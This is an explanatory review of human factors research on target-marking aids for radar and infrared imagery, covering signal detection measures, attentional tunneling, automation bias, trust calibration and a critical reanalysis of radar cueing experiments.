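# Cue reliability, attentional tunneling and trust in aided target recognition

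## How target-marking aids work and how their errors are counted

In aided target recognition, software proposes where targets are in an image, or what they are, and a person makes the decision. The image may come from radar, an infrared camera or a drone. The software usually marks its proposals on the image with boxes, arrows or icons. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, call these marks cues. Cues help people find the targets that are marked, but they can also draw attention away from unmarked targets and lead people to accept marks on things that aren't targets. The harm depends on how often the aid errs, whether it more often misses targets or marks non-targets, and whether its users have a fair idea of both.

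*Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) describes a typical case from the US Air Force. Twelve volunteers searched radar maps of a Florida test range for a Scud missile launcher, a vehicle about 43 feet long. A German truck of similar layout stood nearby as a decoy, along with a smaller communications van. Each map was in shades of green, and in half of the trials it had four white boxes on it. The volunteers clicked on the bright spot they thought most likely to be the launcher, then rated their confidence from 1 to 6. They could click outside the boxes or hide them with a button.

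The boxes came from real software, in which a detector picked out unusually strong radar returns and a second routine grouped neighbouring pixels into regions of interest. A third component was meant to sort vehicles from clutter, but its developers lacked the imagery to train it, so the experiment ran without it. The first two steps produced between 0 and 51 regions per map. See and colleagues kept the four strongest, because earlier studies had suggested that operators do not tolerate more than about four false alarms. On a third of the boxed maps, all four boxes fell on background terrain. On another third, two boxes marked the launcher and the truck, and on the rest, three boxes marked all three vehicles.

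According to See and colleagues, developers' original long-term goal was full automation, with no operator. But the algorithms of the time could not handle unpredictable backgrounds, and loosening their thresholds produced too many false alarms. The older name, automatic target recognition, is still used. DefenseScoop (2026) reported on a US Army notice that uses it for tools meant to help soldiers detect, classify and identify threats while machines clear a path through obstacles.

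### Where to look, what it is, what to do

The boxes on the radar maps showed the operator only where to look, which is called cueing. Cues vary in how much information they give. Bancilhon, Siqi-Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Individual Differences in Reliance on AI-Assisted Visual Search*, include information on the possible presence of a target as well as on its location, so an alert meaning "something in this image" also counts as a cue. In a headset, the designer must also choose whether a cue sits at a fixed place on the display or is world-referenced, meaning it stays on or points to the object as the wearer's head moves.

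Recognition adds a proposal about what the object is, and the military has its own terms for the steps involved. *Acquisition Level Definitions and Observables for Human Targets, Urban Operations* (Self, Miller and Dixon, 2005) sets out the US Army's. Detection means only that something made the observer look closer, for instance by changing magnification. Classification separates tracked from wheeled vehicles, recognition separates a tank from a personnel carrier, and identification gives the model, such as a T80. None of these steps establishes whose side the vehicle is on, so even a correct "T80" label does not settle whether to shoot at it. The Army's definitions from about 1992 had counted allegiance as part of identification, but the 2005 revision removed it.

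A third kind of output proposes an action. In a US Army exercise called Ivy Sting 2, software learned to label derelict vehicles on a firing range as tanks and then generated fire orders against them, according to iHLS's *AI-Aided Target Recognition Tested for Next-Gen Command Prototype*. The division's commander, quoted in ExecutiveGov's *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments*, described the label first as "That's a tank" and then moments later as "I think that's the tank". A plain box does not show whether the identification is certain or tentative, which matters to whoever has to act on it.

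Drones can combine all of these. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) describes an experimental drone system that flies to an area, searches it, and passes back the targets it detects. With current equipment, soldiers search the video by eye, for long periods and over large areas. One squad leader who tried the new system valued being able to choose which targets to nominate for engagement. The Army had not fielded it as of August 2025. An error at the cueing stage wastes some of the soldier's time or hides a target. If the same error carries through to a label and a proposed strike, a person has to catch it later, with less of the original scene in view.

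### Four outcomes, for the aid and for the person

Each place in an image either contains a target or doesn't, and the aid either marks that place or doesn't. A mark on a target is a hit, and a mark on anything else is a false alarm, or false cue. A target without a mark is a miss, also described as an uncued target. When there is no target and no mark, the outcome is a correct rejection.

The operator's answer falls into the same four classes as the aid's, but the two can differ. For example, the operator can reject a box that the aid has drawn around a bush, or find a launcher that the aid missed. A study that reports only how often the final answer was right cannot show which of these happened.

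Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, reduces the four outcomes to two numbers. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d prime", measures how well a person or an aid tells targets from non-targets. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence they require before answering "target". The hit rate is the share of targets that get a "target" answer, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that get one:

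d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of an observer with a hit rate of 0.9332 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3085. The two z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d' is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0, and c is −0.5 × (1.5 − 0.5) = −0.5. A d' of zero would mean the observer could not tell targets from non-targets. A negative c means the observer leans towards answering "target", and a positive c means the observer is cautious about doing so. Some authors reverse the sign of c, so readers have to check which convention a paper uses.

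Percentage correct mixes a person's ability to discriminate with their readiness to answer yes. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, compares two people in a test of memory for faces. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly accepts 16% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% but wrongly accepts half of the new ones. The first scores 84% correct and the second 74%, yet both have a d' of about 2.0, so they discriminate about equally well and the second is just more willing to answer yes. The same distinction applies to cueing, where boxes can improve an operator's discrimination or only make the operator more willing to call something a target.

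The measure d' assumes that the evidence from targets and from non-targets follows two bell curves of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that d' shifts with the criterion when this assumption fails. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 are also a problem because they have no finite z value. The usual correction replaces a perfect hit rate on n trials with (n − 0.5)/n, which is 0.975 for 20 images. As a result, d' depends partly on the number of images shown when performance is close to perfect.

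The formulas also require images without a target, but every radar map contained the launcher. See and colleagues therefore took d' from tables for tasks that involve choosing one item among several, and assumed that the operator was choosing among the three vehicles. That assumption seems questionable among scattered pines, where an operator could mistake a tree for a vehicle.

### What "75% reliable" can mean

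Suppose that software examines 1,000 patches of imagery, of which 10 hold targets. It marks 90% of the targets and wrongly marks 5% of the other patches. On average the count comes out like this:

| | Target in the patch | No target in the patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid marks the patch | 9 hits | 49.5 false alarms | 58.5 |
| Aid stays silent | 1 miss | 940.5 correct silences | 941.5 |

Suppose an aid scans 1,000 image patches, 10 of which contain targets, and marks 90% of the targets and 5% of the empty patches. It classifies about 95% of the patches correctly. But only 9 of its roughly 58 cues mark a target, so its positive predictive value, the share of cues that are correct, is about 15%. An operator who checks every cue will find nothing at about five out of six of them. Targets are so rare that marking 5% of the empty patches produces far more cues than marking 90% of the targets.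 If half of the patches held targets, the same aid would have a positive predictive value of about 95%.

The criterion doesn't reveal the problem either. This aid has a d' of 2.9 and a c of about +0.2, which is usually read as slightly cautious. When it leaves something unmarked, it is right 99.9% of the time, although its single miss is a tenth of all the targets. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because software that never marked anything would score 99%.

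So a phrase like "75% reliable" is ambiguous unless a study states how it calculated the figure. The three aids below assess the same 1,000 patches, and each could be called "75% reliable".

| What the 75% refers to | Also assumed | Cues | Share of cues that are right | Patches judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches judged correctly | 90% of targets marked | 258 | 3.5% | 75% |
| Targets marked | 5% of empty patches marked | 57 | 13% | 95% |
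| Cues that mark a target | 90% of targets marked | 12 | 75% | 99.6% |

An operator would have good reason to ignore the first aid's boxes and to follow most of the third's.

Experiments with equal numbers of target and non-target images avoid the base-rate problem, but a single accuracy figure can still hide which errors the aid makes. A worked example from the University of Birmingham compares doctors with an automated recogniser, both correct in 80% of cases. The doctors miss 20 of 100 signals and raise false alarms on 20 of 100 non-signals, while the recogniser misses 2 and raises 38 false alarms. The recogniser's sensitivity (d') is higher, at 2.36 against 1.68, and its bias (c) is −0.87 against the doctors' 0. Someone working with that recogniser would often have to dismiss false alarms but would rarely encounter a miss.

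Published studies have measured the accuracy of target-marking aids in many different units. Among the studies that See and colleagues review, one set the number of false alarms per image, and another set the number per square degree of scene. Several studies of ship identification gave the percentage of ships that the aid named correctly. Another study fixed the hit rate at 90% and the false-alarm rate at either 10% or 40%, in scenes where about half of the objects were targets. If the false-alarm rates are percentages of the non-targets, about 90% of the aid's marks were correct at the 10% rate and about 69% at the 40% rate.

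Counting false alarms per image or per degree makes sense because a photograph has no natural division into patches, so nobody can count the places where a target is absent. If the imagery above were divided into 10,000 patches instead of 1,000, with every box left where it was, accuracy would rise from 95% to 99.5% and d' from 2.9 to 3.9. The positive predictive value would stay at 15%, because it depends only on the boxes and what lies under them.

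Even the share of correct boxes depends on what counts as correct. Suppose a radar map has boxes on all three vehicles, one of which is a launcher, and a fourth box on the terrain. One of the four boxes is correct if the aid is meant to detect launchers, but three are correct if it is meant to detect vehicles, which makes it "75% reliable". See and colleagues describe such maps as having a hit rate of 100% with three false alarms, and the maps with every box on terrain as having a reliability of 0%. Across all the boxed maps, the software marked the launcher two times in three, and 120 of its 720 boxes (17%) were on the launcher.

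### Words for what people do with the aid

Attentional tunneling means attending to cued places or objects for so long that other important things go unseen. An operator who keeps comparing the four boxes and never looks at the unboxed launcher along the treeline is tunneling. *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management* (Wickens, 2005) treats it as one cause of breakdowns in managing several tasks, and lists head-up displays, compelling 3D displays and fault handling among the conditions that produce it. Researchers usually test for tunneling by comparing how often people find uncued targets when cues mark other things with how often they find them when the same scene has no cues. Eye tracking can also show where people looked and for how long.

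Automation bias is following an aid's output without adequately checking the evidence behind it. For example, an operator clicks on a boxed truck as the launcher without judging its length, the best clue available. To measure this bias, researchers plant wrong cues in scenes where the operator could have seen the error, then compare the resulting mistakes with those people make without the aid. Without that comparison, some ordinary confusion between trucks and launchers would be counted as automation bias.

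Compliance and reliance, which together make up dependence, are narrower terms that describe behaviour, whether or not it is wise. Compliance is acting on the aid's mark, as when a box appears and the operator designates what is in it. Reliance is treating the absence of a mark as a sign that no target is there, as when an operator skips a corner of the map because it has no box. Researchers measure both by counting how often people go along with marks and with their absence, timing responses, or calculating how far c moves from its unaided value in each case. The unaided baseline is needed here too, because an operator who would have clicked on the launcher anyway has not complied with the aid.

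Agreement with the aid does not show whether the operator checked its suggestion. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this point in *RelEYEance* about drone monitoring, where users have to trade speed against verification. They used eye movements to build a measure of reliance, by which they mean dependence of any kind. In *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*, Cao and Huang found that, in a spatial reasoning task, people who spent a larger share of their time looking at an AI's suggestion also agreed with it more often. On a radar map, however, the box surrounds the pixels that the operator ought to check, so a long look at it could mean either dependence or careful verification.

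*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves the person vulnerable. An operator trusts the aid in this sense when they expect its boxes to help them find the launcher among the pines but cannot tell in advance whether the boxes will. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires and rating scales.

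Trust calibration is the match between an operator's trust in an aid and the aid's actual reliability. Trust is poorly calibrated if an operator trusts the boxes just as much on maps where none of them falls on a vehicle as on maps where three do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also separate calibration from resolution, which is poor when large changes in the system's capability bring only small changes in trust. Calibration is hard to measure because a trust rating of 5 out of 7 and a positive predictive value of 15% have no common unit. Researchers can ask people to estimate the percentage of correct cues, which allows a direct comparison but measures a belief about the aid rather than trust. They can also change the aid's reliability and see whether trust ratings change with it.

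A trust rating does not measure how much people use an aid. Lee and See place trust between beliefs about the automation and the intention to use it, and other factors affect whether that intention leads to use. People may trust an aid but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in their own skill also matter. An operator with four seconds per map may click inside a box despite thinking poorly of the software, because there is no time to search the rest of the map. The six-point scale in the radar experiment recorded operators' confidence in their own clicks, which is different from both trust and use.

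## Theories of cued search, attention and trust

How much time a cue saves depends on how long the search would have taken without it. When the target looks much like everything around it, people have to inspect objects more or less one at a time until they find the target, which psychologists call serial self-terminating search. *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) uses this model to calculate how much time a cue in a headset should save, and the same calculation applies to boxes on a radar map.

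### Search time with and without a cue

Let n be the number of objects in the scene, one of which is the target, and let T be the time it takes to inspect an object and dismiss it. The target could turn up at any point in the search, so on average people get through about half of the objects before they reach it. They then spend a further a seconds confirming that it is the target and responding. This gives

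unaided search time = a + nT/2

A correct cue to the target's location leaves only one object to inspect:

search time with a correct location cue = a + T

Warden and colleagues took their estimates from an earlier experiment in their laboratory, in which people looked for one of 32 objects placed around a room. With a = 4.6 seconds and T = 0.29 seconds, the unaided time is 4.6 + 16 × 0.29, or about 9.2 seconds, and the cued time is about 4.9 seconds. The measured times were about 10 and 5 seconds. Later in the paper they give T as about 0.33 seconds, the value the two equations give for times of exactly 10 and 5 seconds. With either value, the cue cuts the time roughly in half.

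Almost all of the remaining 4.9 seconds is a, so a better pointer can hardly reduce the time further. Only faster confirmation can, and that is the step at which a person would notice a wrong cue.

The saving also grows with the number of objects in the scene, n. It equals (n/2 − 1)T, or a little over 4 seconds for 32 objects, nearly 29 seconds for 200, and less than half a second for a police line-up of five.

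Cues that give the location less directly save less time. In the earlier experiment, an arrow that kept pointing at the target saved 5 seconds, a small overhead map saved 4, and a picture of the target saved 1. With the map, people have to translate a position seen from above into a direction in the room, which takes about a second. A picture gives no location, but it lets people skip x objects that are plainly the wrong colour or size. It may also lengthen confirmation from a to a′, because people now have an image to compare the object with. The time becomes a′ + (n − x)T/2. If confirmation took no longer than usual, a saving of one second would mean that the picture ruled out about seven of the 32 objects.

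If the cue points to the wrong object and the target is somewhere else, a person who checks will inspect the cued object, reject it and search the other n − 1. The time lost depends on how long the rejection takes. A bush may need only a glance, but a close lookalike could take as long to reject as a real target takes to confirm.

| With 32 objects | Average time | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 9.2 s | Right |
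| Correct cue | 4.9 s | Right |
| Wrong cue, rejected at a glance | 9.4 s | Right |
| Wrong cue on a close lookalike, rejected after full inspection | up to 14.0 s | Right |
| Wrong cue, followed without a check | 4.9 s or less | Wrong |

When the aid is wrong, people who check it mostly lose time, while people who don't check it give wrong answers without slowing down. A study that recorded only response times would not detect those wrong answers. Behaviour can be a mixture of the two, as in Warden and colleagues' own headset experiment, where people who rejected a wrong arrow took more than three times as long as those who accepted it.

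A cue that is often wrong can still save time for someone who checks it. To match the speed of unaided search, the cue has to be right about 3% of the time if wrong cues are easy to dismiss, and about 52% of the time if every wrong cue falls on a close lookalike.

The model simplifies search by assuming that people inspect objects in random order and that every inspection gives the right result. In practice, colour and size steer people towards likely objects, so the order is rarely random. The model does show how long it takes to establish that a scene contains no further target, which is easy to overlook. People must inspect every object, which takes nT, or 9.3 seconds for the 32 objects.

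### Why people miss unmarked targets

In the model, people stop searching once they have confirmed a target, so they miss any second target that the aid left unmarked. This is one explanation of attentional tunneling. It does not depend on any special effect of cues, because finding an unmarked target first should also end the search. Radiologists call the same failure "satisfaction of search", in which finding one fracture makes them more likely to overlook another. If early stopping is the cause, people should miss more unmarked targets after confirming a correct cue than after rejecting a false one, because in the second case they have not yet found a target.

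Tunneling may also occur because the cue captures attention. Warden and colleagues distinguish marks that appear at the target's location, such as a flashing highlight, from symbolic cues shown elsewhere, such as a picture. People process reliable highlights faster, but a highlight can also capture their attention while they are looking for something else. If this capture causes tunneling, conspicuous marks should do more harm than faint ones, even when people know the marks are worthless. A list of grid references at the edge of the screen should do very little harm. If people with such a list missed as many uncued targets as people with flashing boxes, capture could not be the main cause.

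People may also have learned not to expect targets in unmarked areas. In the earlier example of 1,000 image patches, about one in 940 unmarked patches held a target, so an operator who searched them would nearly always find nothing. But expectations should change with experience, so this explanation would be doubtful if half of the targets went unmarked for a whole session and people noticed this but searched the unmarked areas no more than before.

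People may also fail to check an automated aid because checking takes effort. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had engineering students run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, with software that diagnosed faults. They expected people to check less when checking took more work. Each instrument reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it and disappeared again after 10 seconds, and verifying a diagnosis usually took two to four readings. The equivalent work in imagery would be zooming in or panning to the unmarked part of the scene. If people had the whole image open in front of them and still didn't search the unmarked parts, effort would be a poor explanation.

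These causes can all operate at once, and a single missed target does not show which of them was responsible. Christopher Wickens, whose work on tunneling and task management came up earlier, combines most of them in a model of where people look. In its simplest form,

pull of a location = salience − effort + expectancy + value

with a weight on each term. Salience is how conspicuous the location is, and effort is the work of moving the eyes or head there. Expectancy is how often something new appears there, and value is how much it matters when it does. A box raises the salience of a patch of radar map and, if the aid is any good, its expectancy too. The unmarked treeline is worth as much as before but now has stronger competition.

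Because the model has four adjustable weights, it can fit many patterns of looking after the fact. A fairer test would estimate the weights from scenes without boxes and then predict where people look once the boxes appear. In another test, experimenters could make targets along the treeline both more frequent and more valuable without changing the display. The model would fail if people who knew this looked there no more often. The model predicts where people look but not whether they notice what is there, and this limit matters for imagery.

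### Attention and the failure to check

Tunneling concerns the targets that an aid leaves unmarked. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed in 2010 that attention also explains much of automation bias. In their account, people follow wrong advice for the same reason they fail to monitor an automatic system (often called complacency), which is that their attention has moved from the raw evidence to other work. They expected this mostly when several tasks compete for attention.

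The evidence on monitoring that Lee and See review fits this well. People whose only job was to watch an automated system caught nearly all of its failures. People who also had other tasks caught fewer, and so did highly experienced pilots. Handing the monitoring task back to people for ten minutes substantially improved their detection of later failures.

Decision aids show a similar pattern. Manzey and colleagues summarise two earlier studies with the space-capsule task, in which 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. These participants had generally not opened all the readings they needed. Only a minority of those who had opened them all made the mistake.

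A purely attentional account does not easily explain that minority. Manzey and colleagues' own experiments suggested that people can reach the same wrong answer in different ways. They may not check enough of the evidence, they may see that it contradicts the aid and side with the aid anyway, or they may look straight at it without taking it in. The first and last are failures of attention, but siding with the aid against known evidence is a matter of judgement, and making people look for longer would not prevent it. If most people who followed wrong advice could correctly report the evidence against it, the attentional account would be wrong about the main cause. The account would also be weaker if people with a single task made as many of these errors as people with several.

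In the capsule task, an unopened reading proves that the student did not check. Eye movements on a radar map are more ambiguous because the box and the evidence are in the same place, so researchers would also have to ask people what they saw.

### What a person's trust should follow

Willingness to leave evidence unchecked is presumably related to trust. Besides calibration and resolution, mentioned earlier, Lee and See's theory includes specificity, how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment.

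Suppose that an aid produces equal numbers of cues in open desert and among pines, and that 90% of its cues are right in the desert and 30% among the pines. An operator who expects 60% to be right everywhere underestimates the aid's accuracy in the desert and expects double its actual accuracy among the pines. A study that compared only averages would still find perfect calibration, because 60% of the aid's cues are right overall.

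Lee and See call trust functionally specific when people distinguish between parts of a system, for example between an aid's boxes and its labels. Trust is temporally specific when it changes with the aid's capability from moment to moment, for example as the aircraft crosses from desert into forest. Both depend on what people know about the aid. Lee and See sort this knowledge into performance (what the automation has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). The radar software described earlier picked out strong returns and had no working component for telling vehicles from clutter. An operator who knew this about its process could expect false cues among trees before seeing any.

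Trust also affects what people learn about the aid. Someone who distrusts an automatic controller and switches it off can't see whether it has improved. Someone who trusts it highly may check it less often, miss some of its faults and come to trust it more. Small initial differences in trust can therefore grow until one person always uses the automation and another never does. Lee and See point out that cueing differs from automatic control here, because the cues remain visible even to people who ignore them. This helps only partly, because someone who ignores a cue still won't discover whether it was right, and people can find a target the aid missed only by searching the unmarked ground. Experiments that vary misses and false alarms independently are needed to test whether the two affect behaviour separately.

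The theory also holds that trust has inertia. In the studies that Lee and See review, a fault affected trust most strongly when it occurred, and the remaining effect faded exponentially. Trust also took time to recover after a repair. The speed of this adjustment limits temporal specificity. If trust takes twenty images to adjust and the terrain changes every ten, trust will be wrong much of the time, even in someone who learns from every error.

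People who are disposed to trust automation do not necessarily calibrate their trust poorly. In one study that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of automation failures when the automation's reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, but they offer this only as something to investigate.

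### Trust minus self-confidence

The theory depends on trust influencing what people do, and the evidence for that looks weak at first. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, averaged the published correlations between people's trust ratings and their dependence on automation. The results section gives the average as 0.15, and the discussion gives it as 0.13. At a correlation of 0.15, trust accounts for about 2% of the variance in dependence. The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and some came from experiments with only six people. Trust was somewhat more closely related to monitoring. The average correlation was −0.31 after Patton excluded a study that had not used eye movements, so people who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less.

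Lee and Moray had proposed an explanation in 1992 that would make a weak correlation unsurprising. They studied people running a simulated plant and suggested that the choice between automatic and manual control depends on trust in the automation together with confidence in one's own ability to do the job. Later researchers often express this as a difference:

tendency to use the automation = trust − self-confidence

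Suppose two operators both rate their trust at 6 out of 10, but one rates their own skill at 4 and the other at 8. Trust minus self-rated skill is +2 for the first and −2 for the second, so only the first should hand the task over. Their trust ratings alone would not show this difference.

Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, followed operators of a simulated pasteurization plant over time. A model using trust, self-confidence and each operator's standing bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in their use of three automatic controllers. These figures differ from Patton's 2% partly because Lee tracked the same people from trial to trial and allowed for their individual habits, whereas most of the correlations that Patton averaged compare different people. Trust may be a good predictor of when someone will change their behaviour but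 a poor predictor of who depends on the aid most.

Patton's own experiments also support the idea that people's use of automation depends on the difference between their trust in it and their self-confidence. In a simulated warehouse, people used the automation more when their trust was higher relative to their self-confidence. Making the task harder did not change how much they used it, but it did not change their self-confidence either. In a task of detecting hostile ships, use differed between the easiest and hardest of four levels, and a further experiment linked use to perceived workload. The difference between trust and self-confidence therefore probably does not fully explain use. The idea would be more seriously weakened if training raised people's self-confidence without changing their trust or their use of the aid.

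Self-confidence can be as badly calibrated as trust. Lee and See describe a study in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. Applying the idea to target cues takes care, because Lee and Moray's operators could turn a controller on or off, while boxes usually appear whether or not anyone wants them. The operator then decides whether to accept a box or search the image themselves. On blurred imagery, low self-confidence should make operators more likely to accept the box. That is reasonable if the software is more accurate than they are on blurred images, but the same blur may have caused the software's error.

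### When not checking makes sense

Nobody can check everything, and Lee and See mention an argument by Neville Moray that what looks like careless monitoring may be close to optimal once the cost of checking and the probability of failure are both taken into account. For a single cue, the trade-off comes down to an inequality. Checking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × d × L > C

Here p is the probability that the cue is right, d is the probability that a check would expose a wrong cue, L is the loss from following a wrong cue, and C is the loss from checking.

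Suppose a check takes 3 seconds and exposes nine wrong cues in ten. If following a wrong cue wastes a minute, checking saves time on average only when less than about 94% of the cues are right. If it wastes an hour, checking saves time unless more than 99.9% are right. With a weapon involved, the loss L from following a wrong cue is so large that skipping an available check is very hard to defend, unless the delay is dangerous. A small d, meaning that the check exposes few wrong cues, weakens the case for checking but does not make the cue safe to follow. If the operator can't tell the launcher from the truck in the imagery, looking at the box for longer won't help, and they need a better image or another source.

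The same reasoning applies to unmarked ground. In the earlier example of 1,000 patches and ten targets, assume that inspecting a patch takes 0.29 seconds, the estimate for the objects in the room. An operator who checks the 58 or so cues finds nine targets in about a minute. Searching the 941 unmarked patches takes another four and a half minutes and yields at most one more. An operator with a queue of maps might sensibly skip this search, but an operator clearing a route for vehicles should not.

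Operators can't decide well when to check the aid's results without a fair idea of how often it is wrong and in what sort of place. An operator who leaves a pine forest unchecked because the aid did well in the desert is making an error, even if it saves time. A missed failure is weak evidence of carelessness by itself, because even the best checking policy will let some failures through. Experimenters can learn more by changing the stakes, the aid's reliability or the time or effort a check takes, and telling participants about the change. Participants who weigh the effort of checking against its benefit should then check more or less often to match, and those who don't adjust probably aren't weighing the two at all.

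## Experiments with radar and infrared imagery

In the radar experiment by See and colleagues, the 12 volunteers looked for the Scud launcher on 180 maps with boxes and on the same 180 without, and the order of the two sets varied from person to person. None of them had used radar operationally, though nine had taken part in earlier laboratory studies with this kind of image. They had no time limit but were told to be quick and accurate. A click counted as correct if it fell within 10 pixels of the launcher's centre, about the launcher's length.

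The volunteers found the launcher on 79% of the maps with or without the boxes, although See and colleagues had expected the boxes to improve accuracy. Sensitivity (d') was 1.8 and correct answers took about 5.5 seconds in both conditions. Only the volunteers' confidence changed, from an average of 4.1 on the six-point scale without boxes to 4.4 with them.

This comparison is sound because the same people saw the same maps in both conditions. Confidence rose most where the task was hardest. Among scattered pines, it rose from 3.1 to 3.8, while accuracy went from 63% to 62%. In an open field, the volunteers were right about 95% of the time without help, and the boxes mostly seem to have slowed them down, since correct answers took 4.3 seconds instead of 3.2. The serial search model would predict something like this, because an open field contains few objects to inspect and four boxes add to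 them.

See and colleagues count the extra confidence as a benefit because they prefer a confident operator to an equally accurate one who has no faith in their own abilities. That is hard to accept. Confidence is useful when it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, because an operator in doubt can then ask for another radar pass. An operator who becomes more confident but no more accurate will ask for fewer extra passes and make just as many mistakes.

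### When every box was wrong

See and colleagues found no overall effect on accuracy, and then made an unplanned comparison of the different kinds of boxed map with the unaided condition. The percentages of correct answers were as follows.

| | Open field | Treeline | Scattered pines | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 95 | 80 | 63 | 79 |
| All four boxes on terrain | 100 | 61 | 51 | 71 |
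| Launcher and truck boxed | 95 | 91 | 53 | 80 |
| All three vehicles boxed | 86 | 96 | 82 | 88 |

They concluded that an aid whose cues are all false is worse than no aid. The fall in accuracy from 79% to 71% was statistically significant, but the fall in d' from 1.8 to 1.6 was not. Correct answers on these maps took 8.3 seconds on average, nearly three seconds longer than without boxes.

The problem is that false cues were not randomly assigned to maps. The software drew boxes on the strongest radar returns, so whether they fell on vehicles depended on what was in the map. The comparison is therefore between 20 particular maps at each site and the average of all 60 maps there.

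In the open field, every volunteer found the launcher on every map where all four boxes were false, and volunteers did worst on the maps where all three vehicles had boxes. It is much more likely that the 20 maps with false cues happened to be easy than that false cues helped people and correct cues hurt them.

Every map also appeared without its boxes, so the data needed to settle this existed, but See and colleagues give unaided scores only for each site as a whole, not for the separate groups of 20 maps. Those scores are compatible with the boxes having had no effect on accuracy. If they had none, the three boxed groups at each site should average out to the unaided score, and they nearly do, at 94%, 83% and 62% with boxes against 95%, 80% and 63% without. Average times among the pines were also similar, at 8.2 seconds with boxes and 8.6 without, even though correct answers took 14.5 seconds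 when all the boxes were false. The boxes may still have had an effect, since harm from false cues and help from correct ones could have cancelled out.

The spread of the scores also suggests that some maps were much harder than others. On the open-field maps with all three vehicles boxed, the volunteers' scores had a standard deviation of only 3 percentage points. If all 20 maps had been equally hard, chance would have produced one of about 8 points. Most likely, nearly everyone succeeded on the same 17 or so maps and failed on the same few. The 180 maps also appear to have come from only 98 distinct scenes, 87 originals and 11 mirror images, so one hard scene could have counted more than once.

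On the pine maps with only false boxes, the standard deviation was 29 points. Perhaps the boxes misled only some people, or perhaps only some people could recognise the launcher on those maps, with or without boxes.

See and colleagues also thought that the volunteers did better with three vehicles boxed than with two because they noticed that the software could tell vehicles from clutter. The choice of maps could also explain the difference. Novak, Owirka and colleagues (1997), in *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP*, explain that a detector of the same type, part of a US system called SAIP, looks for objects with high radar contrast. Away from the open field, the vehicles may well stand out to people too on maps where such a detector finds all three. Ewing, Redding and Kettler (2007), in *Human target detection performance using synthetic-aperture radar imagery in a quasi-operational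 context*, treated target contrast and background clutter as the two image properties whose effects on unaided analysts they most needed to measure.

Among the pines, the volunteers were almost as accurate on maps where every box was false (51% right) as on maps where the launcher and truck had boxes (53%), but they rated their confidence at 2.5 on the former and 4.3 on the latter. Their confidence seems to have depended on whether the boxes fell on something that looked like a vehicle, even when this did not help them choose the right one.

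See and colleagues had to leave out the classifier, but a working one might not have helped much. The classifier that Novak and colleagues tested identified 93.9% of test images correctly at a resolution of 0.3 metres but only 45.4% at 1 metre, and the maps of the Florida range were coarser still. Superresolution processing, which sharpens the image before classification, raised accuracy at 1 metre to 73.4%.

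### The same images with and without marks

*Evaluating the benefits of assisted target recognition* (2001) states that a test must isolate the aid's contribution from everything else that affects the analyst. Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007), in *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*, came closer to this by pairing each set of marked radar images with an unmarked set of mirror images. Their 12 participants were expert analysts from the Israeli Air Force. Each image contained 10 to 18 items, including both targets and distractors, and the analysts clicked on every item they took for a target. Red rectangles simulated the aid. Either 80%, 50% or 33% of the rectangles were on real targets, and the analysts knew the figure in advance.

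| Share of rectangles that were right | Targets selected, without aid | Targets selected, with aid | Distractors selected, without aid | Distractors selected, with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58% | 71% | 18% | 27% |
| 50% | 69% | 69% | 24% | 23% |
| 33% | 66% | 52% | 26% | 21% |

With the most reliable aid, the analysts selected more targets and more distractors, and with the least reliable aid they selected fewer of both. Sensitivity did not change significantly with the aid's reliability. Setter and colleagues conclude that the aid changed the analysts' criterion but not their ability to tell targets from distractors. The criterion c, calculated from the average rates, fell from about 0.37 to 0.03 with the 80% aid and rose from about 0.12 to 0.38 with the 33% aid.

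With the worst aid, analysts found 52% of the targets, although they would have gone on finding 66% if they had ignored the rectangles. Being strict with marked items makes sense when two marks in three are wrong, but the published rates combine marked and unmarked items, so they don't show which kind the additional missed targets were. Some of the change may also have come from the announced figure rather than from experience with the aid.

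The results in the unaided columns are also relevant to the earlier radar experiment. Without an aid, the same analysts found between 58% and 69% of the targets, depending on the image set. That 11-point difference is larger than the 8-point fall that See and colleagues attributed to false cues.

The same group then ran a larger study for the US Air Force, *An Examination of SAR Image Interpretation Aids* (Setter, Marciano and colleagues, 2008). They gave 25 analysts 72 images each, but excluded five analysts from the results because they knew too little about radar targets. The simulated aid marked 80% of the targets, and 80% of its marks were right. The analysts selected 84% of the targets it had marked, but also about 40% of the distractors it had wrongly marked.

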